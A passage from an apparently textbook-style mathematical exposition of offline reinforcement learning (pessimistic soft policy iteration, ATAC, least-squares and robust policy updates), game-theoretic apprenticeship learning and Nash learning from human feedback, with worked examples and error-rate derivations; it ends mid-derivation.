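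In November 2026, Lin and colleagues proved that this method needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ episodes to reach an error of ε if it collects fresh data for every update, as expected from about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε² episodes each. A version that reuses data from all past policies needs only on the order of ε⁻² episodes, but its error also includes a projection term that depends on how expressive the policy class is.

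## Offline reinforcement learning: pessimistic soft policy iteration

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset of N transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and must choose a policy without further interaction with the environment. This setting suits problems where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare. If the learner overestimates an action, it cannot correct the estimate by trying the action and collecting new data, as an exploring learner can.

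### Why value estimates must be pessimistic

Suppose the taxi driver has a log that contains only hours worked in the suburb. The log determines the value of staying there, 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5, but is consistent with any value between 0 and 10 for the centre. If the driver estimates the centre's value as 10, crossing appears to be worth 9, so the driver crosses. If an hour in the centre actually pays only 0.1, the return is 0.9. An estimate of 0 for the centre keeps the driver in the suburb and guarantees a return of 5. In the original problem, where the centre pays 1, staying gives a return 4 lower than crossing, but the driver could not have learned this from the log.

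Overestimates also arise when every action appears in the data. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average. A policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to choose one whose value is overestimated.

Offline guarantees therefore compare the learned policy with a comparator policy π_cp that the data cover, rather than with the best policy overall. The simplest measure of coverage is C, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the comparator's occupancy measure to the data distribution. If a coin-tossing driver collects the log, the pair "stay in the centre" makes up 0.225 of the data and 0.9 of the best policy's time, so C = 4. For the suburb-only log, C is infinite for every policy that ever crosses.

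### The PSPI algorithm

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined pessimistic values with multiplicative weights in an algorithm called pessimistic soft policy iteration, or PSPI. It needs a measure of how well a candidate value function f fits a policy π. Write f(s,π) for the average of f(s,a) over the actions of π, and define the Bellman operator by

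(T^π f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) f(s′,π).

The true Q-function of π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged. For any other f, the difference f − T^π f is the Bellman error.

From a uniform policy π_1 and a class F of candidate functions, PSPI repeats two steps K times:

1. The critic finds the f_k in F that minimises f(s_0,π_k) + λE(f,π_k), where s_0 is the starting state and E estimates the mean squared Bellman error on the data.
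2. The actor sets π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(ηf_k(s,a)) in every state.

The output is the mixture policy of π_1 to π_K.

The squared difference between f(s,a) and the observed r + γf(s′,π) is a biased estimate of E because it includes the randomness of the next state as well as the Bellman error. PSPI removes this noise by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same targets. The correction works if F is nearly complete, meaning it contains a close match to T^π f for every f in F and every policy the algorithm may produce.

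Pessimism enters only through f(s_0,π_k), the predicted return from the start state. Earlier methods subtracted a penalty from the value of every rarely seen state-action pair, and these penalties can add up to far more caution than is necessary given the data. Xie and colleagues instead choose the function that predicts the lowest return among those that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. For linear value functions and a small number of actions, a slower version of their method needs about d times fewer samples than a penalty-based predecessor, where d is the number of features.

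### Splitting the value gap

The analysis separates the actor's error from the critic's. Take any function f and policy π, and write E_cp for an average over the comparator's occupancy measure. The cancellation that proves the performance difference lemma, with f(s,π) in place of the value function, gives

J(π_cp) − f(s_0,π) = (1/(1−γ)) E_cp[(T^π f)(s,a) − f(s,π)].

The bracket equals f(s,a) − f(s,π) plus (T^π f − f)(s,a). If we follow π instead of π_cp, the first of these parts averages to zero, so

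J(π) − f(s_0,π) = (1/(1−γ)) E_π[T^π f − f].

Subtracting the second equation from the first, setting π = π_k and f = f_k, and averaging over the K updates gives the split. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, state it for the mixture policy π̂ as

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) = (1/(1−γ)) × (1/K) Σ_k { E_cp[f_k(s,π_cp) − f_k(s,π_k)] + E_cp[T^{π_k}f_k − f_k] + E_k[f_k − T^{π_k}f_k] },

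where E_k averages over the occupancy measure of π_k. The first term is the actor's average regret on the gains f_k. The other two are Bellman errors of the critic.

The last term equals (1−γ)(f_k(s_0,π_k) − J(π_k)), which is zero or negative whenever the critic does not overestimate the return of π_k. Pessimism only has to ensure this, and it can do so even if the data contain no information about the states that π_k visits. The middle term involves only the comparator's states and actions, and it is at most √C times the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data. With C = 4 and γ = 0.9, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 adds at most 1 to the value gap. Xie and colleagues replace C with a finer measure, defined as the largest factor by which the mean squared Bellman error of any f in F can grow from the data distribution to the comparator's. This measure can be much smaller than C when the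 functions in F generalise well.

Optimistic algorithms divide the work the other way round, with bonuses controlling the comparator's term and exploration the term under π_k.

### The actor's share of the error

PSPI updates each state separately, so the exchange of sum and expectation from MDP-E applies, and the actor's term is an average of ordinary experts regrets. The gains lie between 0 and V_max, which is 1/(1−γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. The multiplicative-weights bound then gives

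(1/K) Σ_k E_cp[f_k(s,π_cp) − f_k(s,π_k)] ≤ V_max √(KL(π_cp‖π_1)/(2K)),

where the divergence is an average over the states that π_cp visits and η = √(8 KL(π_cp‖π_1)/K)/V_max. For a uniform start, the actor's contribution to the value gap is therefore at most the bound of the adversarial template.

The ideal η depends on an unknown comparator, but a rough guess is enough. A step size c times the ideal one multiplies the bound by (c + 1/c)/2, so being off by a factor of two increases the bound by 25%.

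Xie and colleagues' bound has log A in place of the KL term, which makes it useless for continuous actions such as motor torques. Li and colleagues show that the same proof works with the KL term and with integrals in place of sums. If π_1 and π_cp both choose actions from normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every direction, the KL divergence in a state is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Means three standard deviations apart give a divergence of 4.5, which is about the value of log A for a uniform start over 90 discrete actions.

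A deterministic comparator still has infinite divergence from any continuous starting distribution. For a bounded convex set of actions in d dimensions, Li and colleagues get around this by comparing the learner with a small neighbourhood of the best action, a copy of the whole action set shrunk by a factor of K. A uniform start gives this neighbourhood probability K^(−d), which contributes d ln K where the discrete bound has ln A. If the critic's values change by at most L per unit of distance and the action set has diameter B, the regret per update is at most

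V_max √(d ln K/(2K)) + LB/K.

For a robot arm with seven joints and 10,000 updates, the first term is 0.057V_max. Sampling from the updated policy can be difficult, but it is easy in some cases, such as when the critic is a downward-curving quadratic function of the action and the current policy is normal. The new policy is then also normal, and the update only changes its mean and covariance.

### Why the error does not fall like 1/K

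Natural policy gradient with exact values has an error of order 1/K because each update raises the return, and these improvements telescope to a fixed total. PSPI uses the same update, but f_k is not the Q-function of π_k. Xie and colleagues' proof treats it as the exact Q-function of π_k in an altered MDP, with the same transitions as the real one but with the reward

f_k(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) f_k(s′,π_k).

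The update from π_k to π_{k+1} improves the return in that altered MDP. The critic then selects f_{k+1}, which belongs to an MDP with different rewards. The improvements therefore no longer add up to a bounded total, and only the adversarial bound applies.

The gains can alternate even in a problem with one state and two actions. Suppose the rewards (1,0) and (0,1) fit the logged data equally well, and the critic picks whichever pair gives the current policy the lower return. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the critic can pick (1,0), and the actor shifts towards the first action. The critic then switches to (0,1), the actor shifts back, and the cycle repeats. These are the alternating gains that make multiplicative weights lose about ηV_max²/8 per round. Every second update lowers the true return, whichever rewards are the true ones. More data would narrow the critic's choice,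 and the reversals stop once the data determine which action is better.

### How many updates for N samples

More updates reduce the actor's error but can loosen the bound on the critic's error. The policy π_k is a softmax of the sum of all earlier critics, so a run of K updates can produce about |F|^K different policies. The estimate of the Bellman error has to be accurate for all of these policies at once. Its squared error is therefore of order K ln|F|/N, where K ln|F| is the logarithm of the number of policies and N is the number of samples.

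The weight λ determines how this squared error, ε, affects the value gap. We ignore factors of V_max and 1/(1−γ). Comparing the critic's choice f_k with the true Q-function shows that f_k overestimates the return by at most λε and has a mean squared Bellman error of order 1/λ, so a large λ risks losing pessimism, while a small one allows values that are inconsistent with the Bellman equation. The contributions to the value gap, λε and 1/√λ, are equal when λ = ε^(−2/3), which makes each ε^(1/3), or (K/N)^(1/3).

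The actor's error is of order K^(−1/2), and the critic's is of order (K/N)^(1/3). The two are equal when K = N^(2/5), which gives a total error of order N^(−1/5), the rate that Xie and colleagues report. They regard the count of policies in the critic's bound as conservative. For linear value functions, a sum of critics is also linear, so the number of distinguishable policies hardly depends on K. The critic's error is then of order N^(−1/3) regardless of the number of updates, and K = N^(2/3) updates reduce the actor's error to the same order.

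In one version that Li and colleagues describe, the critic instead minimises f(s_0,π_k) over only the functions whose estimated Bellman error is below a threshold. This reduces the order of its error from ε^(1/3) to √ε, but requires solving a constrained optimisation problem. Balancing the two errors in the same way gives the remaining rows of the table, which ignores constants and logarithms.

| Critic | Value functions | Updates K | Total error | K for a million samples | Data needed to cut the error by ten |
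|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | general | N^(2/5) | N^(−1/5) | 250 | 100,000 times as much |
| Penalty λ | linear | N^(2/3) | N^(−1/3) | 10,000 | 1,000 times as much |
| Threshold | general | N^(1/2) | N^(−1/4) | 1,000 | 10,000 times as much |
| Threshold | linear | N | N^(−1/2) | 1,000,000 | 100 times as much |

Xie and colleagues also analyse an exhaustive search for the policy with the best pessimistic value. This search has no optimisation error and achieves a rate of N^(−1/2) for general value functions, but it is intractable for large policy classes.

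### Policies with shared parameters

PSPI's policy has no parameters of its own, but in practice the actor is usually a separate neural network π_θ. Updating θ changes the policy in many states at once, and Li and colleagues call the resulting difficulty contextual coupling.

As with TRPO and PPO, a policy change that helps in one state may hurt in another, and the right compromise depends on how often π_cp visits each state, which the learner does not know. The learner can weight states by their frequency in the data, but even with coverage, low average regret under those weights does not guarantee low average regret under the comparator's. Negative regret in one state can cancel positive regret in another, so the average over the data may be small even when the comparator visits only the state with positive regret.

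The paper proves that this problem makes a whole class of methods fail, those with local updates. An update θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ηv_k is local if v_k depends only on the earlier parameters and on statistics of states drawn from the data, such as the critics' values, the recorded actions and the policy's probabilities. One local method maximises PSPI's mirror-descent objective, averaged over the data, within the policy class.

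The proof uses two problems with one decision each, so γ = 0. Both have states s_1 and s_2 and actions 0 and 1, and in both states action 1 gives reward 1 and action 0 gives reward 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses action 1 with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1+e^(−θ)) in s_1 and σ(−θ) in s_2, so the two probabilities always sum to one. The data contain all four state-action pairs equally often. The problems differ only in their starting state, which is always s_1 in one and always s_2 in the other.

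The critic is exact, since the value of an action is its reward. A local update receives the same information in both problems, so it produces the same sequence of parameters, or the same distribution over sequences if it is random. The comparators are θ = ln 3 in the first problem and θ = −ln 3 in the second, and each has a return of 3/4. For any θ, the learner's returns in the two problems are σ(θ) and σ(−θ), which sum to 1, so its two gaps sum to 1/2. The average gap is therefore at least 1/4 in at least one of the problems, however many updates the learner makes. This holds even with infinite data and good coverage (C = 3).

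This construction assumes that the learner doesn't know where episodes start, though real learners often do, and no behaviour policy in either problem could have visited both states. Li and colleagues remove both limitations with a three-state MDP that has a known starting state and data from a real behaviour policy. From the start, every policy in the class moves to s_1 with probability 5/8 and to s_2 with probability 3/8, and the episode then stays in that state. The behaviour policy reaches the two states equally often. At θ = 0 the data are symmetric between raising and lowering θ, so any deterministic local update that treats the two directions alike stays at zero. Its return is 1.5, while the comparator's is 1.6875. This second result is narrower because it requires the symmetry and requires θ to start at exactly zero.

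Non-local methods can avoid this problem by reweighting the data to match how often the current policy visits each state. Multiplying the probability ratios along each trajectory does this exactly, but the weights soon become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 steps is about a million. Estimating the ratio of state frequencies directly avoids these products, but it often requires data that cover every policy, a requirement that pessimism was meant to remove.

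### Least-squares and robust updates

The alternative is to keep local updates and add an assumption. The regret lemma for natural policy gradient carries over to the offline setting, with the critic's advantage A_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) − f_k(s,π_k) in place of the true one. Apart from an optimisation term of order 1/√K, the regret is the average of

err_k = E_cp[A_k(s,a) − v_k·∇ln π_k(a|s)].

Li and colleagues propose two ways of choosing v_k to keep this error small when the data do not follow the comparator's distribution.

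The least-squares policy update (LSPU) minimises the mean squared difference between A_k and v_k·∇ln π_k over the data. Squared errors are never negative, so errors in one state can't cancel those in another, and moving from the data distribution to the comparator's multiplies the mean squared error by at most C. LSPU is natural policy gradient with its regression run on the fixed dataset, without reweighting.

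The distributionally robust policy update (DRPU) controls err_k more directly. The comparator's distribution is some reweighting of the data, with weights between 0 and C that average to one. DRPU chooses v_k to minimise the largest absolute average error over all such reweightings. To find this largest error for a given v_k, it averages the worst 1/C of the errors in either direction (the worst quarter when C = 4). A linear program finds the best v_k, or a closely related convex program does if the limit on the length of v_k is Euclidean.

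Both bounds on the average regret have three parts. In the table, D is KL(π_cp‖π_1), L is the smoothness constant of ln π_θ, G bounds the length of its gradient, W bounds the length of v_k in LSPU, and c_1 and c_2 measure the complexity of the policy and value classes. The table omits constants and terms of order 1/N.

| Part of the bound | LSPU | DRPU |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | W√(LD/K) | V_max√(LD/K) |
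| Bias from a poor fit | √(Cε) | ε̃ |
| Estimation | G√(Cεc_1/(λ_min N)) | V_max(G+1)√(Cc_2/N) |

Here ε is the mean squared error of the best fit on the data, ε̃ is the worst reweighted error of DRPU's best fit, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix for ∇ln π_k.

The bias does not shrink with more updates or more data, so the usefulness of the bounds depends on its size. When both methods have the same length limit, DRPU's ε̃ is never larger than LSPU's √(Cε), and it can be much smaller when the errors are concentrated. For example, if C = 4 and a fit is wrong by 1 on 1% of the data and exact elsewhere, LSPU's formula gives 0.2 and DRPU's gives 0.04. However, DRPU needs a reasonably tight value of C as an input.

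LSPU has the advantage when the fit is perfect. The algorithm computes A_k itself, so its regression targets contain no noise, and once N passes a threshold the regression recovers v_k exactly, with zero estimation error. The fit is perfect for softmax policies with a separate parameter for each state-action pair, and for log-linear policies that share their features with a linear critic. In the log-linear case, LSPU makes the same update as PSPI. Even with a perfect fit, a small λ_min weakens the bound, because the length limit W can be as large as GV_max/λ_min and the number of updates needed grows with W².

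Both methods are consistent with the hardness result, because no single v fits the advantages perfectly in the two-problem example. Matching them would take v = 1 in s_1 and v = −1 in s_2. At θ = 0, both methods choose v = 0, so θ never changes and a gap of 1/4 remains in each problem. The bias terms are 0.87 for LSPU and 0.5 for DRPU, so the bounds hold but are loose.

### The link to behaviour cloning

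If the data come from the comparator itself, no reweighting is needed and DRPU has only to match two averages, choosing v_k so that

v_k·E_cp[∇ln π_k(a|s)] = E_cp[A_k(s,a)].

The vector E_cp[∇ln π_k] is the direction that increases the likelihood of the comparator's actions fastest. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, follows the same direction to copy a demonstrator and ignores rewards. In DRPU, the critic sets only the size and sign of the step. The update moves towards the comparator while the comparator looks better than the current policy. Once the current policy looks better, the right-hand side is negative and the update moves away. This does not harm the regret, because those rounds already count in the learner's favour.

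Li and colleagues compare the two updates in an MDP with three states, where the state never changes during an episode. One action gives rewards of 1, 4 and 4 in the three states, and the other gives 2 in every state. The policy has one parameter, γ is 0.9, and the comparator, which also supplies the data, always takes the first action. DRPU's return approached the comparator's and its err_k fell close to zero, while LSPU levelled off at a worse policy.

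The difference is small in absolute terms. The comparator's return is 30 and the best possible return is 33.3. With exact values, LSPU's update becomes zero at a return of about 29.8, because its squared loss gives too much weight to the state where the comparator's action is wrong. DRPU stops at a return of 30, although a larger parameter would give about 30.3. The experiment illustrates the difference in bias but provides little evidence of how either update would perform with a neural network.

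### ATAC and the no-regret oracle

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the critic is pessimistic about. In PSPI, the critic lowers the predicted return of the current policy. In their algorithm, ATAC, it lowers the policy's predicted advantage over the behaviour policy μ that collected the data. It minimises

E_μ[f(s,π) − f(s,a)] + βE(f,π),

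where a is the recorded action and β sets the weight of Bellman consistency.

With unlimited data and a rich enough value class, the policy that does best against this critic is at least as good as μ for every β ≥ 0. When f is the true Q-function of π, the first term equals (1−γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) by the performance difference lemma, and the Bellman error is zero. The critic's minimum can't exceed this value, so the first term at the critic's choice of f is a lower bound on the true improvement. This term is zero for π = μ whatever f is, so if the policy class contains μ, the best policy has a lower bound of at least zero. PSPI has no such guarantee when λ is badly chosen, which matters because λ is difficult to tune without access to the environment. On one benchmark task, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10.

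The theoretical version of ATAC passes each f_k to a "no-regret policy optimization oracle", which returns the next policy, and outputs the mixture policy. Multiplicative weights in every state is such an oracle. For a separate policy network, the hardness result shows that no local update can be such an oracle in general, even with exact critics and good coverage. ATAC's theorems remain true, but for such actors much of the difficulty is in satisfying the oracle assumption, which includes fitting the actor to the critic. Li and colleagues similarly criticise the assumption as strong and say it can hide where the actor's error comes from. The objection is weaker when the comparator is the behaviour policy, because the data then weight the states correctly. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which trains the actor against two adversarial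 critics, also relies on a no-regret oracle.

ATAC's practical version replaces the oracle with gradient steps on a neural network and consistently outperformed leading methods on the continuous-control tasks of D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. These scores are weak evidence that its actor has low regret, because ATAC can perform well even when trained on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained ATAC, PSPI and other offline algorithms on data whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The policies often performed well, and ATAC's often beat the policy that collected the data on a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling. Pessimism makes a policy avoid situations absent from the data. Recordings of the robot typically end when it falls,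 so a policy that stays within the data also stays upright, whatever rewards the actor is maximising.

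## Two-player methods: apprenticeship learning and preference games

The critics in PSPI and ATAC already act as opponents, because they assign pessimistic values in response to the actor's policy. If both players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, learn with low regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This gives a way to solve some reinforcement-learning problems without a known reward function.

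### From two regrets to an equilibrium

Suppose the first player picks a distribution x over the rows of a payoff matrix G, and the second picks a distribution y over its columns. The first receives xᵀGy and the second receives −xᵀGy. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The duality gap of a pair (x, y),

max_{x′} x′ᵀGy − min_{y′} xᵀGy′,

is the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

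After T rounds with strategies x_t and y_t, the regrets are

Regret₁ = max_{x′} Σ_t x′ᵀGy_t − Σ_t x_tᵀGy_t and Regret₂ = Σ_t x_tᵀGy_t − min_{y′} Σ_t x_tᵀGy′.

When we add them, the payoffs the players actually received cancel. The remaining sums depend only on the average strategies x̄ and ȳ, because the payoff is linear in each strategy. Dividing by T gives

max_{x′} x′ᵀGȳ − min_{y′} x̄ᵀGy′ = (Regret₁ + Regret₂)/T.

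If both players use multiplicative weights, the gap of the averages is therefore of order 1/√T.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied a learner whose opponent sees x_t and plays a best reply to it. Such an opponent's regret is never positive, so the learner's regret alone bounds the gap. The gap tends to zero as T grows, which proves von Neumann's minmax theorem, which says that when both players play optimally, it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first.

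### Averages converge while play spirals outwards

The theorem covers only the averages. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability ½. Suppose both use multiplicative weights with η = 0.5, and the first player starts by playing heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The table shows the rounds in which the first player's probability of heads changes direction.

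| Round | First player's probability of heads | Its average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 35 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The one-round identity from the experts proof explains the outward spiral. We add the two players' identities, using the equilibrium strategies as comparators. If an equilibrium gives every action positive probability, its strategies earn the value of the game against any opponent, so the comparators' gains sum to zero. The learners' own gains also sum to zero, and each ln Z_t is at least η times that learner's gain, so the total KL divergence of the equilibrium from the players' strategies never falls. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this for all games with such an equilibrium.

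In matching pennies, the players' average strategies converge even with a constant step size η. The change in one player's log-odds after T rounds is 4ηT times the distance of the opponent's average from ½. Each lap of the strategies' outward spiral takes longer than the last, so the log-odds grow only like √T, and the averages stay within about 0.7/√T of ½.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. In the continuous-time limit the divergence stays constant, and *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With discrete steps, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) found that play does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021)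 found that, in a stochastic version, play concentrates around deterministic strategies, the opposite of the equilibrium in matching pennies.

### Apprenticeship learning

In apprenticeship learning, the learner sees an expert's behaviour but not the reward function. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated this as a game between a policy and a reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted average of k known features, such as a car's speed, with unknown weights w. Write μ(π) for the vector of expected discounted feature totals under π, and μ_E for the expert's. The game is

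max_π min_w w·(μ(π) − μ_E),

where π may be a mixture policy.

The game's value is at least zero. By the minmax theorem we may fix the weights first, and some policy is then at least as good as the expert for the resulting reward. The value can be positive. Suppose a taxi apprentice knows only that the hourly rates in the suburb and the centre are positive and add up to one. The features are the hours worked in each district. A coin-tossing expert has discounted totals of 2.75 in the suburb and 2.25 in the centre. An apprentice that draws "work in the suburb" or "work in the centre" with equal probability has totals of 5 and 4.5. Both are 2.25 higher than the expert's, so the apprentice earns 2.25 more whatever the rates are.

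The improvement depends on knowing that more of each feature is better. If the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend also including its negative. Doing this for every feature makes the value of the game zero, and the apprentice then imitates the expert, including the expert's faults.

Their algorithm, MWAL, uses multiplicative weights to set the reward, shifting weight towards the features on which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. In each iteration, the policy player solves the MDP for the current weights. With k features, and with exact solutions and features, MWAL needs about 40 ln k/(ε(1−γ))² iterations for an error of ε. For ten features, γ = 0.99 and an error of 10, where returns lie between −100 and 100, it must solve about 9,300 MDPs. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature totals, has a bound of order k ln k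 instead of ln k.

MWAL returns a mixture policy. At least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee, but identifying it requires the true reward.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in a small driving simulator. When the expert drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times per second, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced the collisions, while MWAL drove as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. When the expert drove slowly and tried to crash, MWAL drove at medium speed without collisions. The features encoded that speed is good and collisions are bad, so these gains came from prior knowledge as well as the demonstrations.

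Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided solving an MDP in every iteration by letting both players take a single mirror-descent step. The policy player uses optimistic multiplicative updates like those of OPPO. The other player raises the cost of state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert, and lowers it elsewhere. The learner's average shortfall against the expert over K episodes, for the worst cost function with values in [0,1], is of order

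H²S√(A/K) + √(H³SA/N),

where N is the number of expert trajectories. The first term comes from the regrets of the two players and the second from limited expert data, so more episodes do not reduce the second. For H = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, the second term falls to 1 only after about 400,000 trajectories, ignoring constants. A narrower class of cost functions can need far fewer.

Shani and colleagues argue that a learner imitating an expert still needs to explore. A few demonstrations do not reveal the transition probabilities even in states the expert visits, so the learner may stray and not know how to return. In their tabular tests, exploration bonuses lowered regret for every number of trajectories they tried. A neural-network version without bonuses, trained on ten trajectories per task, did at least as well as GAIL, a standard method, on simulated robot control tasks. Cost functions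 linear in the state features worked almost as well as neural-network cost functions.

### Asking the expert during training

A learner can sometimes ask the expert what it would do in states the learner reaches. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) shows that such queries reduce what the learner must be able to represent. Its algorithm, OVI, needs a function class F that contains the expert's Q-function Q^E, but it doesn't need a policy class that contains the expert's policy. The Q-function can be much simpler than the policy, since it need not record how the expert chooses between equally good actions.

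OVI uses the version of the performance difference lemma that weights states by the learner's visits:

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h E_π[Σ_a (π_E(a|s_h) − π(a|s_h)) Q^E(s_h,a)].

This version did not help in the analysis of MDP-E. OVI deals with the changing state weights by learning the policy one time step at a time. Once the policy for steps 1 to h−1 is final, the distribution of states at step h is fixed.

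OVI handles the unknown Q-values by setting up a game at each step. One player picks the function in F that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, and the policy player responds with a multiplicative-weights update on that function. Because the first player always plays a best response, only the policy player's regret needs to be bounded.

After K updates, OVI averages the K action distributions in each state. This is safe here, although similar averaging turned two good taxi policies into one that chose actions by coin toss. The state distribution is fixed, and Q^E assumes that the expert takes over from the next step, so the objective is linear in the current step's policy.

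If the total reward of an episode is at most R, then K is of order H²R² ln A/ε², and the number of expert queries is of order H⁵R⁴ ln A ln|F|/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The factor 1/ε⁴ arises because, as in PSPI, the estimates must be accurate for every policy that K updates can produce. If F is convex, this factor improves to 1/ε².

Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough under this assumption. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with only two candidate Q-functions in which every offline algorithm needs a number of expert trajectories proportional to the number of states divided by ε. A learner that matches the expert's return may visit different states that the recordings don't cover. A correct class of reward functions is also not enough, even with interaction, because the learner can't tell from rewards which actions lead to the rewarding states.

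In four simple control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger, an interactive method that copies the expert's actions, did well when the learner had 64 units per layer but got worse as the learner got smaller. OVI did best across the range of widths. These tests used a single policy for all time steps, which the theorem does not cover.

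### A value function against an occupancy measure

An ordinary MDP with known rewards can also be written as a game. In the version that Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, study, one player chooses a distribution μ over state-action pairs and the other a value function v. With returns multiplied by 1−γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1, the payoff to the first player is

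L(v,μ) = E[v(s_0)] + Σ_{s,a} μ(s,a) [r(s,a) + (γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s))/(1−γ)].

The distribution μ does not have to satisfy the flow constraints of an occupancy measure. The value player can choose v to exploit any violation. This avoids the projection that makes O-REPS computationally demanding.

Let μ̄ be the average distribution after N rounds, and let π̂(a|s) ∝ μ̄(s,a) be the policy the algorithm returns. Earlier analyses compared the players with the optimal pair (v*, μ*), and their error bounds contained a factor of 1/((1−γ) min_s p(s)), where p is the starting distribution. Cheng and colleagues instead compare the players with (v̂, μ*), where v̂ is the value function of π̂.

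Two facts make this choice work. If μ is a true occupancy measure, the terms in v cancel and L equals the policy's return, so L(v,μ*) is the best possible return for every v. In L(v̂,μ̄), the bracket is the advantage under π̂, which averages to zero in each state, so L(v̂,μ̄) is the return of π̂. The value gap is therefore

(1/N) Σ_n [L(v_n,μ*) − L(v̂,μ_n)],

which is the sum of the two players' regrets divided by N. The comparator v̂ depends on the whole run, but regret bounds allow comparators chosen in hindsight.

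With a simulator, mirror descent needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)²ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an error of ε in these scaled returns. For ordinary returns, the power of 1−γ is four, one more than in the lower bound for this setting, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. The mirror descent bound improves on earlier saddle-point bounds by a factor of S²/(1−γ)², which is 10⁸ for 100 states at the same γ. The algorithm returns a single policy because it averages distributions over state-action pairs instead of action probabilities.

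Restricting the function classes adds a further error of at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of the distance from μ* to the nearest available distribution and twice the distance from v̂ to the nearest available value function.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Language-model training often uses human comparisons between pairs of responses. Training against a fixed reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. Such scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. For example, if three equally large groups of people rank three responses A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

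Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the problem as a two-player game. Each player proposes a response, and the payoff is the probability that people prefer it to the other player's response. An equilibrium policy, or von Neumann winner, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, it chooses each response with probability ⅓.

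The game is symmetric, so one policy can play against itself. At update t, the gain of response y is its probability of beating a response drawn from π_t. The policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the average policy's win rate against its strongest opponent is ½ − Regret_T/T. Swamy and colleagues used this argument in 2024 for self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which needs of order 1/ε² preference queries to bring that win rate within ε of ½. For 1,000 possible responses, the multiplicative-weights bound guarantees a win rate of at least 0.49 against any opponent after about 34,500 updates.

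Using the average policy is impractical for a large network. Averaging the parameters of many networks does not average their policies, so an exact mixture requires storing every network and drawing one for each response. A thousand copies of a model with two billion parameters occupy about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A useful method therefore needs a guarantee for the last iterate.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. Each update mixes the current policy with the reference, then takes a mirror-descent step against the mixture. After N queries, the KL divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the last policy is of order 1/(β²N).

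Matching pennies shows how such a penalty stops the spiral. Near the equilibrium, each plain update multiplies the distance in log-odds by √(1+η²). A KL penalty towards the uniform distribution divides that factor by 1+ηβ, so play moves towards the equilibrium if η is below about 2β. Convergence is fastest at η = β, where each update divides the squared distance by 1+β². For β = 0.01, each update reduces the squared distance by only about 0.01%.

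### Using the opponent's predictability

Both players change their strategies slowly, so the next gains will resemble the latest ones. The ordinary regret bound ignores this. Mirror prox, also called the extragradient method, which Nemirovski published in 2004, takes each step twice. Write z = (x,y) for both strategies, g(z) for the two players' gain vectors, and D for the sum of their KL divergences. From z_t, the method

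- takes a provisional step to w_t, the maximiser of η⟨g(z_t),z⟩ − D(z‖z_t);
- returns to z_t and takes the real step to z_{t+1}, the maximiser of η⟨g(w_t),z⟩ − D(z‖z_t).

Adding the optimality conditions of the two steps gives, for any comparator u,

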